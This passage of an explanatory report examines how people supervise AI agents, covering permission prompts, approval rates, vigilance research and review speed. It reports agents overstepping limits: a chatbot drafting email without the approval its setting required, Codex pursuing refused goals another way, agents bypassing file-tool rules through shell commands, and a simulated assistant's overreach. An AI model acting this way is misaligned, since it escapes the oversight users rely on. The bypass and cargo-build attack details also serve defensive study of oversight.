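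The error rate therefore depends on whose standard the researchers apply. They classed one of the ten completed recipe lists as correct, four as acceptable and five as wrong. Half of the lists failed by that standard, but nine would have failed if the researchers had required the complete list that the task asked for.

Users can change their standard because they have learned something. Three participants discovered that the aquarium charged different prices on different days. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. None of them could have specified this before knowing that prices varied. But a user may also settle for a wrong answer because it is already there and correcting it would be tedious. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking users to write down what they need before they see the result, then recording what they change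 and why.

The agent's assumptions also make the result harder to judge. Magentic-UI usually took the easiest path on a website. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. For the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that they didn't. Unless someone noticed, the same family would get one answer as residents and the other as non-residents.

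Some participants in the controlled study disagreed with the assumptions they were shown and said they would have changed them for their own use. The study counted a saving of $61 on passes to the children's museum among its correct results. If a participant from Oregon had rejected that result because their own family would pay a different price, the study would have recorded a false alarm.

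## Approving an agent's actions one by one

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for the user, but the user still has to work out what the requested action would do. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

### From request to permission

A coding agent's language model can't touch files itself. It writes requests, and a surrounding program called a harness carries them out. A request passes through four steps:

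1. The model asks to use a tool, for example to edit a file or run a command.
2. The harness compares the request with its rules, which tell it to go ahead, refuse or ask.
3. If the rule is to ask, the harness pauses the run and shows the user the request.
4. The user answers. The harness either carries out the request or tells the model that the user refused, and the model chooses its next step.

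What triggers a prompt therefore depends on the product. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared how six coding tools treat files by default:

| Tool | Changing a file in the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
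| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

These rules apply only to the harness's own file tools. The agent can also run shell commands, and most harnesses check the text of each command against a list of patterns to determine whether the user must approve it.

In one example, a user told Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file just outside the project. The approval prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked for the file, edited it with `sed -i` and searched the result. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". As worded, this option covers more than that edit, because `sed -i` can change text in any file the agent can write to.

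Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" permission widens what the agent may do, and that the products have no systematic way to narrow it again. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Once they had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, they found no way to withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when reopened.

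They also found that an agent may act without asking even when the user has chosen to be asked. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking and then said it had inferred permission from their request. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

A refusal can also cover less than the user intends, because the agent may still pursue the same goal in another way. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

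### A command whose effect is invisible

An agent that has finished editing a Rust program may ask to run `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling it. A developer may approve this command many times a day.

Building the program can also run scripts from other people's packages. Zhong and colleagues describe how, if an attacker has tampered with one of these packages, its script silently reads the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. The approval prompt still shows only `cargo build`.

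The text is the same whether the package is safe or malicious, so a user who judges by the text alone cannot tell the two apart, however carefully they read (*d′* = 0). To do better, they would have to inspect the packages or know from another source that the agent had just added an unfamiliar one.

A user with the right knowledge can tell what other short commands will do. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted "~" stands for that directory. An experienced user could have spotted the danger.

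Users could more easily judge a prompt about a command's effect than one about the command itself. Zhong and colleagues built a system that lets a package build start and prompts the user only when the build script tries to open the SSH key. The prompt names the file, so the user can refuse without knowing anything about the package.

### What 290 reports of file damage can show

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports describe 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet been shown to cause harm.

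The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels. A report could have several causes. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105.

In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the request. At least six reports involved both problems. In one case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

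User review contributed to 36% of the reports, but this isn't the share of approvals that go wrong, because the reports leave out harmless approvals and harmful requests that users refused. The 80 cases are also weak evidence of how well people read prompts, because these users had chosen not to see them.

Where the researchers could tell, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, but the reports largely leave out damage that nobody noticed.

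### Why practitioners say yes

To find out how people decide, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Nine of the interviewees worked in Sweden, 13 worked for large companies and 14 used AI assistants daily. The researchers asked 107 of the survey respondents about permissions.

Of these respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. They could choose more than one answer, and some probably do all three at different times.

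Interviewees were more willing to approve an action that fitted the task they had given the agent, and they also considered what could go wrong. Almost all survey respondents (98.1%) were more likely to allow actions that only read files, and 82.2% were more likely to approve actions in an isolated environment. About three quarters (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

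These rules of thumb save time and are often sensible. But letting an agent read files can still cause harm, because a leaked password can't be made secret again. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified. Most of Salerno's respondents (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but they can only apply that rule if the prompt lists the files the agent will read.

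Other reasons were unrelated to the action itself. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver. A third was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

The study relies on self-reports, and its volunteers may have had unusually strong views on the subject. It explains why practitioners approve requests but doesn't measure how many bad ones they approve.

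### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Whether that rate is too high depends on how many of the requests deserve approval.

Suppose two users each review 1,000 requests from an agent, 50 of which they should refuse. Dana refuses 45 of the bad requests and 25 good ones. Eli refuses 70 requests at random, which stops only three or four of the bad ones. Both approve 93% of the requests, while a perfect reviewer would approve 95%.

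*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researcher knew which requests went beyond the task. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

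The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreach. They could clearly tell the two apart, although they still let through many actions that the user had never requested. They approved 73% of all actions, but this share would have been much higher if overreach had been as rare as it presumably is in everyday use.

Even here, what counts as an error is debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan classed this as overreach, but many travelers might welcome it. Excluding that item, participants stopped 68% of the overreach. The prompts they saw also described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, so these figures wouldn't apply to a prompt like `cargo build`. Participants also had no real money or data at risk.

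Some users avoid prompts by approving everything automatically. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions did this about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Full auto-approval leaves no prompts to answer, so the 93% figure can only apply to sessions in which people still saw prompts.

The increase may have causes other than carelessness. Claude Code asks about each action by default, and Anthropic notes that some users may be adjusting the settings to their taste as they get to know the product. The most experienced users in the data also used the product unusually often. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day.

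Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. Blockchain News gives Anthropic's figures as about 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones, where a turn is the work Claude does in response to one message. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users interrupt not much more often, although their rate is nearly double. People who no longer approve each action can only step in by interrupting, so some of the additional interruptions may replace refusals they would once have given at a prompt.

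### Does attention wear off?

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. People who have seen the same warning many times may stop taking in its content, even if they aren't tired and never decided to ignore it. Salerno and colleagues cite experiments by Vance and colleagues (2018) as evidence that repeated exposure can reduce attention to warnings. Vance and colleagues followed people over time as they saw repeated security warnings, using brain scans, eye tracking and field tests, which can pick up a loss of attention that people might not report.

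Agent prompts seem likely to have the same effect. They look alike, usually concern harmless actions, and disappear when the user approves them. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

But habituation is only one possible explanation. People may be tired of making decisions, in which case they would check better after a break. They may also have worked out that checking isn't worth the time. If one prompt in 500 is wrong and each takes ten seconds to check, a user spends 83 minutes checking for every bad request they might catch. That isn't worth it to avoid a mistake that takes five minutes to undo, but it is to avoid one that wipes a hard drive.

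None of the agent studies above followed the same people over weeks to see whether they came to refuse fewer bad requests. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in just over two minutes, which is too short to show what happens after hundreds. Anthropic's usage data cover months, but they record what users approved and not whether they should have. A suitable experiment would plant bad requests early and late in several weeks of normal use. It could also change the look of some prompts to help distinguish habituation from fatigue, because a new design should restore attention lost to habituation but not attention lost to fatigue.

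Simulations can't fill this gap because their results depend on an assumption about how quickly attention fades. For example, a user might have a 90% chance of catching a bad request at the first prompt, with that chance falling by 1% of its current value at each further prompt. If the bad request is equally likely to appear at any of 50 prompts, the user will catch it 71% of the time. If the chance falls by 5% per prompt instead, the user will catch it 33% of the time.

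A sensitivity analysis like this shows how much the result depends on the rate of fatigue, but it can't establish the real rate. The same caution applies to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), in which a simulated approver gave in to floods of requests 45% to 60% of the time. The paper stresses that it has no data on people.

### Fewer prompts, better chosen

If too many prompts wear people out, an agent could ask for approval only for actions that matter. Users would then have more attention for each decision and less reason to turn prompts off.

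For 44 participants in Yan's experiment, a language model had marked in advance which actions needed approval. It marked ten of the 18 actions, including all seven cases of overreach. This is close to ideal, since it also cut the number of prompts by almost half.

Participants also took longer over each decision, averaging about 12 seconds compared with 8 for those who saw all 18 prompts. But they stopped 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the group with all 18. The difference is small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence that fewer prompts made people better or worse at stopping overreach. Any benefit might appear only in longer use, when people have time to tire of prompts.

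In practice, the selection will also miss some harmful actions. If *q* is the share of harmful actions that lead to a prompt and *h* the share of those that the user refuses, then

$$\text{share stopped by the user} = q \times h$$

If the user is prompted for every action, *q* is 1, and a user who refuses 60% of harmful requests stops 60% of harmful actions. If a filter decides when to prompt and misses 14% of harmful actions, the user has to refuse 70% of the harmful requests they do see to still stop 60% overall. If they refuse only 60% of those requests, they stop 52% of harmful actions.

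The 14% comes from another part of Yan's work, a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend money or delete files. When Yan simulated a rule banning one kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Many of the tools were deliberately hard to classify, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use. It might well be higher for tools with intentionally misleading descriptions, which Yan did not test.

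The reports of file damage contain many such gaps. In 77 of them, according to Zhong and colleagues, the agent could get around the rules for file tools by running a command. If the harness blocked it from reading a file, for example, it could print the contents with `cat`. In another 52 (some reports may count in both groups), the filter checked the text of a command rather than its effect. A filter that asks the user before running the usual delete command, `rm`, may let an agent delete the same file through Python without asking, so paying attention to prompts would not help the user stop it.

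Users could choose which kinds of action the agent asks about. Yan had 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and saw an average of 10.9 prompts. Yet this setup stopped only 40% of the overreach, about 20 percentage points less than when people had to approve every action.

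Overreach that ran without a prompt explains little of this. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when asked. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules.

Those two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the strictest participants had answered "never" and so saw no prompts for those actions. But the total of 148 out of 245 already counts everything the "never" rules blocked, so their absence from the prompts can't explain the whole difference. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, or choosing "ask" may have left them inclined to say yes, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

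A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both cases of overreach without interfering with any assigned task. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 preferred to be asked. When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed.

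## How attention declines over long runs

An approval prompt interrupts a user whose mind has wandered, but someone who watches a run without prompts has to stay attentive unaided, often through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Psychologists began to study this kind of monitoring during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more and more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that these observers were well trained and obviously motivated.

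### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his best-known experiment in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so only seven to ten of every 1,000 movements were skips. Some participants watched for two hours without a break.

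Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of the two hours, according to National Academies Press. Later experiments with many other tasks confirmed the decline. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

People also missed signals from the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. People detected roughly 67% to 85% of the signals at the start and between 50% and 75% by the end.

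Mackworth also tested ways to restore attention. A half-hour break restored it fully, but telling participants that they were entering a danger zone, where more skips would occur, had no effect. In another version, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply when the message arrived, but waiting for it had made them worse overall. A user who watches an agent while waiting for a colleague's reply is in a similar position.

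Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that few people's results follow the smooth decline of the group average. They also describe Hancock's argument that the decline is largely a product of experiments in which someone else imposes the monitoring task. A study of people examining mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, found no fall in sensitivity over time. But drivers in automated cars do get worse at detecting critical events, even in realistic conditions, so the decline isn't confined to laboratory clock-watching tasks.

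### Lost sensitivity, a stricter threshold or a wandering eye

The detection rate can fall because the watcher's sensitivity (*d′*) drops, so a skip looks more like an ordinary step, or because the response criterion (*c*) rises, so the watcher needs stronger evidence before reporting a skip. False alarms help distinguish the two, because if only the criterion rises, false alarms fall along with correct detections.

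Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people detect fewer signals over time because they get worse at telling signals from noise (a loss of sensitivity) or because they become more reluctant to report them (a stricter criterion). That year, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter with time, which often explained the whole decline in detections. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

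Two years later, Parasuraman reported that, in the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events followed one another quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard they remembered. It did not fall when everything they needed for the comparison was in front of them. See and colleagues (1995) then analyzed 138 experimental conditions from 42 newer studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, including many that lacked one or both of these features.

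Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that such losses of sensitivity may be an artifact, because most of these tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. Suppose a watcher catches 80% of signals at first and 60% later, with no false alarms in either period. This looks like lost sensitivity because the detection rate fell and the false alarm rate didn't, but the false alarm rate was already zero and couldn't fall.

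To get around the problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included words for other kinds of animal, which provoked false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the targets and these confusing words, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity did not decline. Critics replied that the paper ignored large parts of the older evidence, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees that dismissing sensitivity loss in general goes too far.

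Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, that people may stop looking for a while. In an invented example, a watcher detects 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct steps, so *d′* is 2.1 and *c* is 0.2. Later the watcher looks only half the time, but judges just as well when looking. The detection rate drops to 40% and the false-alarm rate to 5%. These rates give a *d′* of 1.4 and a *c* of 0.9, as if the watcher had become less sensitive and more reluctant to object, although neither has happened.

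McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated lapses of attention from a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity by varying how strong the signals were, since someone who isn't looking will miss even an obvious one. They found evidence for all three. Other researchers then applied the method to a larger dataset and found that lapses explained what had looked like lost sensitivity. The evidence for a stricter criterion and for lapses is therefore better than the evidence for lost sensitivity.

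The three causes lead a user supervising an agent to miss the same error in different ways. If the agent books a museum visit for the wrong day, a user with a strict criterion notices that the date looks odd but lets it pass. A user with reduced sensitivity reads the date and sees nothing odd. A user whose attention has lapsed never reads it. A clearer date display could help the user with reduced sensitivity, but not the one whose attention has lapsed.

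### Why attention gives out

Psychologists also disagree about what makes attention decline. One explanation, the overload account, is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it. Detection falls further when the task is more demanding or the watcher has slept badly, which supports this account.

According to the underload account, the task is so monotonous that people get bored and start doing it mindlessly. In mind-wandering theories, their attention also shifts to their own thoughts. In some experiments, people did worse on an easy task than when doing two tasks at once, and they reported more unrelated thoughts as the session went on.

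Both accounts could be right for different tasks. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which detection declined under low and high mental load but not under medium load, though this result doesn't always replicate. Watching a cursor scroll through search results for 20 minutes is probably closer to underload, while following the reasoning of an agent that edits ten files is probably closer to overload. A more detailed trace might make the first task less boring but the second more demanding.

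Two other theories assume that people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the start. According to the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task. According to the opportunity-cost model, attention declines because people weigh, consciously or not, the value of continuing to watch against the value of other things they could be doing. If that model is right, watching an agent should be especially hard to sustain, because people delegate work so that they can do something else.

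### Time, rarity and trust

A user who misses an agent's mistake at step 180 of a run may have been watching for too long, may have stopped expecting errors because the first 179 steps were right, or may have come to trust the agent after weeks of good work. These explanations are easy to confuse because an agent that rarely fails also gives its users long, uneventful runs and good reasons for trust.

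*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun separated the effect of time from that of target rarity. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger, which happened in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the group. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. Participants also became somewhat more reluctant to report targets as time passed, and rarity strengthened this effect. Their ability to tell targets from other rows did not change over time.

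Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had participants look for tools among other objects in pictures. Participants missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one. They searched one picture at a time, so the misses did not come from staring at a display for hours waiting for something to happen.

Expectations also carry over from earlier experience. Several studies cited by National Academies Press found that people who had practiced with frequent signals later did better than those who had practiced with rare ones, whichever rate they then faced. A user who learned to supervise with an error-prone agent might therefore stay watchful for a while after switching to a better one. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, detection dropped sharply after a single correct program, which would suggest the opposite, but that result came from only six people.

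Craig attributed part of the decline over time to the same kind of learning, as people discover how rare signals are. He analyzed 30 published studies and found that participants tended to expect too many signals at first, then reported fewer until the number of reports roughly matched the number of signals.

Trust built by past success is the hardest of the three to isolate. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for its effect on monitoring. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation that alternated between more and less reliable periods. Participants who had other tasks to do missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant. This complacency did not appear when monitoring was their only task. Many users do other work while an agent runs, and they might monitor a consistent agent less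 closely than an erratic one.

Even attentive users may find it harder to step in if they no longer understand what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of an automated adviser. After the adviser failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had worked by hand, an effect known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Similarly, a user who notices that an agent has edited the wrong file may still need to find out why it opened that file before deciding what to undo.

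Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that all of this applies to agents, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to follow the agent's reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan, which often come faster than they can read, while also deciding what to approve. Over months, they may lose the skills they would need to judge the work. The paper argues from earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and includes no new experiment. It makes a good case that agents create the conditions for complacency and loss of understanding, but it can't show how much worse users become at detecting mistakes.

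### When a better agent leads to fewer missed errors

Becoming less suspicious of a reliable agent can be reasonable. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes the total cost of misses and false alarms. If *p* is the share of steps that are wrong, and a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, then under the usual assumption of two normal curves with the same spread, the best criterion is

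$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

For a user with a *d′* of 2.5, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and one step in 10 is wrong, the best criterion is −0.32. The user then catches 94% of errors but also objects to 18% of correct steps. If the agent improves to one error in 200 steps, the best criterion rises to 0.92, and the same user should catch only 63% of errors but object to 1.5% of correct steps. Over 1,000 steps, false alarms fall from about 158 to about 15.

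A lower detection rate therefore doesn't prove that users have become careless. What matters more to them is how many errors get past them. If *H* is the detection rate, then

$$\text{errors missed per 1,000 steps} = 1{,}000 \times p \times (1-H)$$

Real users may lose more than the ideal one. Suppose that their detection rate falls by half, from 80% to 40%, as the agent improves:

| Agent's error rate | Errors per 1,000 steps | Detection rate | Errors missed |
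|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 40% | 3 |

The users have become much worse at checking, yet 17 fewer errors get through. Even if they stopped checking entirely, they would miss only five. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the old and new agent, the improvement wins as long as

$$\frac{1-H_2}{1-H_1} < \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Here the right-hand side is 20, so the share of errors that users miss would have to grow more than twentyfold to cancel the benefit. That is possible only if users caught over 95% of errors to begin with. For example, if the old agent made 100 errors and the new one makes 5, a user who caught 98% of the old agent's errors and catches 40% of the new one's goes from missing two errors to missing three. In the studies described earlier, users caught far less than 95% of errors.

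When an agent's error rate improves less, a smaller drop in detection can cancel the benefit. If the error rate falls from one in 10 steps to one in 12, the agent makes about 83 errors per 1,000 steps instead of 100. If detection also drops from 80% to 75%, users miss about 21 of those errors, compared with 20 before.

The number of missed errors can also fall by more than the harm they cause. In the example, missed errors fell from 20 to three, but the benefit would disappear if each remaining error did about seven times as much harm, or if users trusted the new agent with about seven times as many steps. People tend to hand over more work as an agent improves, and errors per 1,000 steps is then the wrong measure because it leaves out the added work.

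Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

As agents improve, users also have to watch longer between mistakes. The browser agent in Guo and colleagues' dataset took an average of 12 to 13 seconds per action. At that speed, an agent with one error in 10 steps makes a mistake about every two minutes, which is close to the rate of skips on Mackworth's clock. An agent with one error in 200 steps makes a mistake about every 42 minutes, so a user could watch for half an hour, long enough for the usual decline in attention, before the first mistake appears.

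### The strain of checking

Checking AI output can be tiring even when people have plenty to do. According to CHI 2026 map's review, *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang, 2026) had 60 people work on three Python tasks. The researchers compared suggestions inside the code editor, a chat window, a structured way of writing prompts, and no AI. All three kinds of help used the same language model, so differences between them came from the way people used it.

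Participants reported a lower workload with AI, finished faster and wrote more correct programs. But their stress and fatigue increased over the three tasks. The researchers calculated a "verification load" for each person from failed attempts, the time until the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between windows. This load statistically accounted for part of the increase in stress and fatigue.

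This is some evidence that checking and repairing AI output tires people, but the index may also reflect other difficulties. A confusing task could cause both more rewriting and more stress, whether or not anyone was checking the AI. Pauses are also ambiguous, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent more of their time not typing on the tasks where they resolved a silent defect. A high verification load might therefore partly reflect the careful reading that catches errors.

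The experiment by Fan and colleagues also took place in one session, apart from a small check the next day, and the assistants did not run long tasks by themselves. It provides no direct evidence of how many errors a tired user misses, since it measured whether the finished programs were correct rather than whether users detected particular errors.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased workload. Participants had to understand existing code, so the AI's explanation did not replace any of their reading. They had to both understand the program and compare the explanation with their own understanding, which the paper calls a dual task. The extra load was about the same for short and long programs, and Java programming experience did not reduce it.

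These findings may be compatible, because an assistant that writes a program saves its user work, while one that explains a program gives its user something else to check. Supervising an agent can involve both, since the user doesn't write the code but has to understand it and verify the agent's explanation of its changes.

Long-term use of AI may leave people spending more of their day checking its work, which is the tiring part. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found that they spent less effort on routine code and that their work had shifted from creating toward verifying. A practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt pressure to do more because AI made more possible, but was accountable for the results and still had to check them "line by line".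 Such interviews explain why people find checking exhausting but don't measure whether they do it worse by the end of the day.

### How supervising an agent differs from watching a clock

The most direct test would be to plant the same error early or late in a long run and compare how often people catch it. A search turned up no experiments that measure how detection changes with time spent supervising a language-model agent. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved during their session, but that doesn't rule out fatigue, because practice and feedback could have outweighed it.

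Mackworth's results also don't transfer directly to users of AI agents, because his signals were so brief. Each skip of the pointer was over within a second, and a participant who looked away at that moment could not see it later. An agent's wrong date usually stays on the page for a while and remains in the trace permanently. Broadbent concluded from the research up to 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible. Users who check a finished trace should therefore be less prone to this decline than users who watch the cursor live, although they can still get tired or bored.

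Users who read a trace can set their own pace, stopping at a confusing step to compare it with the instruction. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people detect more when they control how fast the material appears.

Many runs are too short for attention to fade. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. At the browser agent's speed, ten steps take about two minutes. But a user may supervise dozens of short runs in a day, and nobody seems to know how much attention recovers between them.

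The browser agent also produces only about five events a minute, far fewer than the fast tasks in which Parasuraman found lost sensitivity. If his analysis carries over, users of such an agent should mainly become more reluctant to object. However, many users compare the agent's actions with an instruction they remember, and relying on memory was his other condition for lost sensitivity. Monitoring an agent that acts several times a second, or several agents at once, could meet both conditions.

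Watching an agent run is also more varied than watching a moving pointer, and experiments with complex displays give mixed results. According to National Academies Press, Jerison found that people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people who monitored six to 36 sources barely declined in detection over several hours, but they missed many signals throughout. If supervising agents resembles Adams's tasks, comparing the first and last half-hour would show little decline even though users were missing errors throughout.

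Users can leave an agent to work and come back later, which Mackworth's participants could do only if their schedule included a break. Time away may restore a user's attention, but the agent may have changed its plan, edited files or settled on an assumption in the meantime, whereas Mackworth's clock was the same after a break.

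## Agents that work faster than people can check

Even a rested and attentive user can fall behind an agent. An action may take effect before the user can respond, the agent may write more than the user has time to read, or one agent may go wrong while the user is busy with another. These problems need different solutions. For example, a faster stop button doesn't help a reviewer who has 1,200 lines of code to read.

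### Actions that finish within seconds

Research on automated driving shows how quickly people can step in when a machine reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. Take-over time runs from when the car asks the driver to take over, or something dangerous happens on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In that time, the driver has to notice the signal, understand it, choose a response and get their hands and feet into position.

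Drivers took over in 2.72 seconds on average, but results from individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, so the figures reflect both how urgent the situation felt and how fast people can react.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
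|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, such as reading | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Getting a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

A handheld device may slow drivers down so much because they have to move their hands back to the wheel. In other research by the same group, this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the signal. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found a larger benefit from alerts, which were associated with 64.7% shorter take-over times.

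2.72 seconds is at best a lower bound on the time someone needs to judge an unfamiliar software action. A driver who sees a stationary car ahead recognizes the danger and knows that braking will help, but a user who sees an agent about to run an unfamiliar command has to read it, remember what they asked for and work out what the command would do. Also, 486 of the 520 driving averages came from drivers who received a request to take over, and a user gets no such signal when a defect is silent.

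The driving studies also measure time only until the driver's first response, even if that response is bad. In some, drivers under pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Similarly, a user who stops an agent halfway through moving a folder may end up with files in two places. Zhang and colleagues add that the averages leave out drivers who never responded, and that crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average.

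A user can sometimes react faster than the average driver. If the agent suddenly opens their bank account, a user with a finger on the stop key might need only a second to stop it, because they can see at once that something is wrong.

The browser agent in Guo and colleagues' dataset took 12 to 13 seconds per action, which leaves users time to react and perhaps to judge a simple click. But a command that deletes a folder may finish in under half a second, which is less than the shortest average reaction time in the driving studies. Even users who watch closely can't stop such a command once it has started.

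### How long 1,200 lines take to read

Code that waits for approval gives the reviewer more time, but reading it carefully is slow. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which they review their own work and record the defects they find. When they reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, they found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

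If an agent submits a change of 1,200 lines, reading it at the recommended rate takes

$$\frac{1{,}200\ \text{lines}}{200\ \text{lines per hour}} = 6\ \text{hours}$$

Even after six hours, the reviewer might miss almost half of the defects. A reviewer of an agent's code may also need longer than the developers in the study, who already understood the programs they had written. But some of the 1,200 lines may be routine and need little attention. The study also doesn't prove that slowing down a hasty reviewer would help as much, since careful developers may both read more slowly and find more defects.

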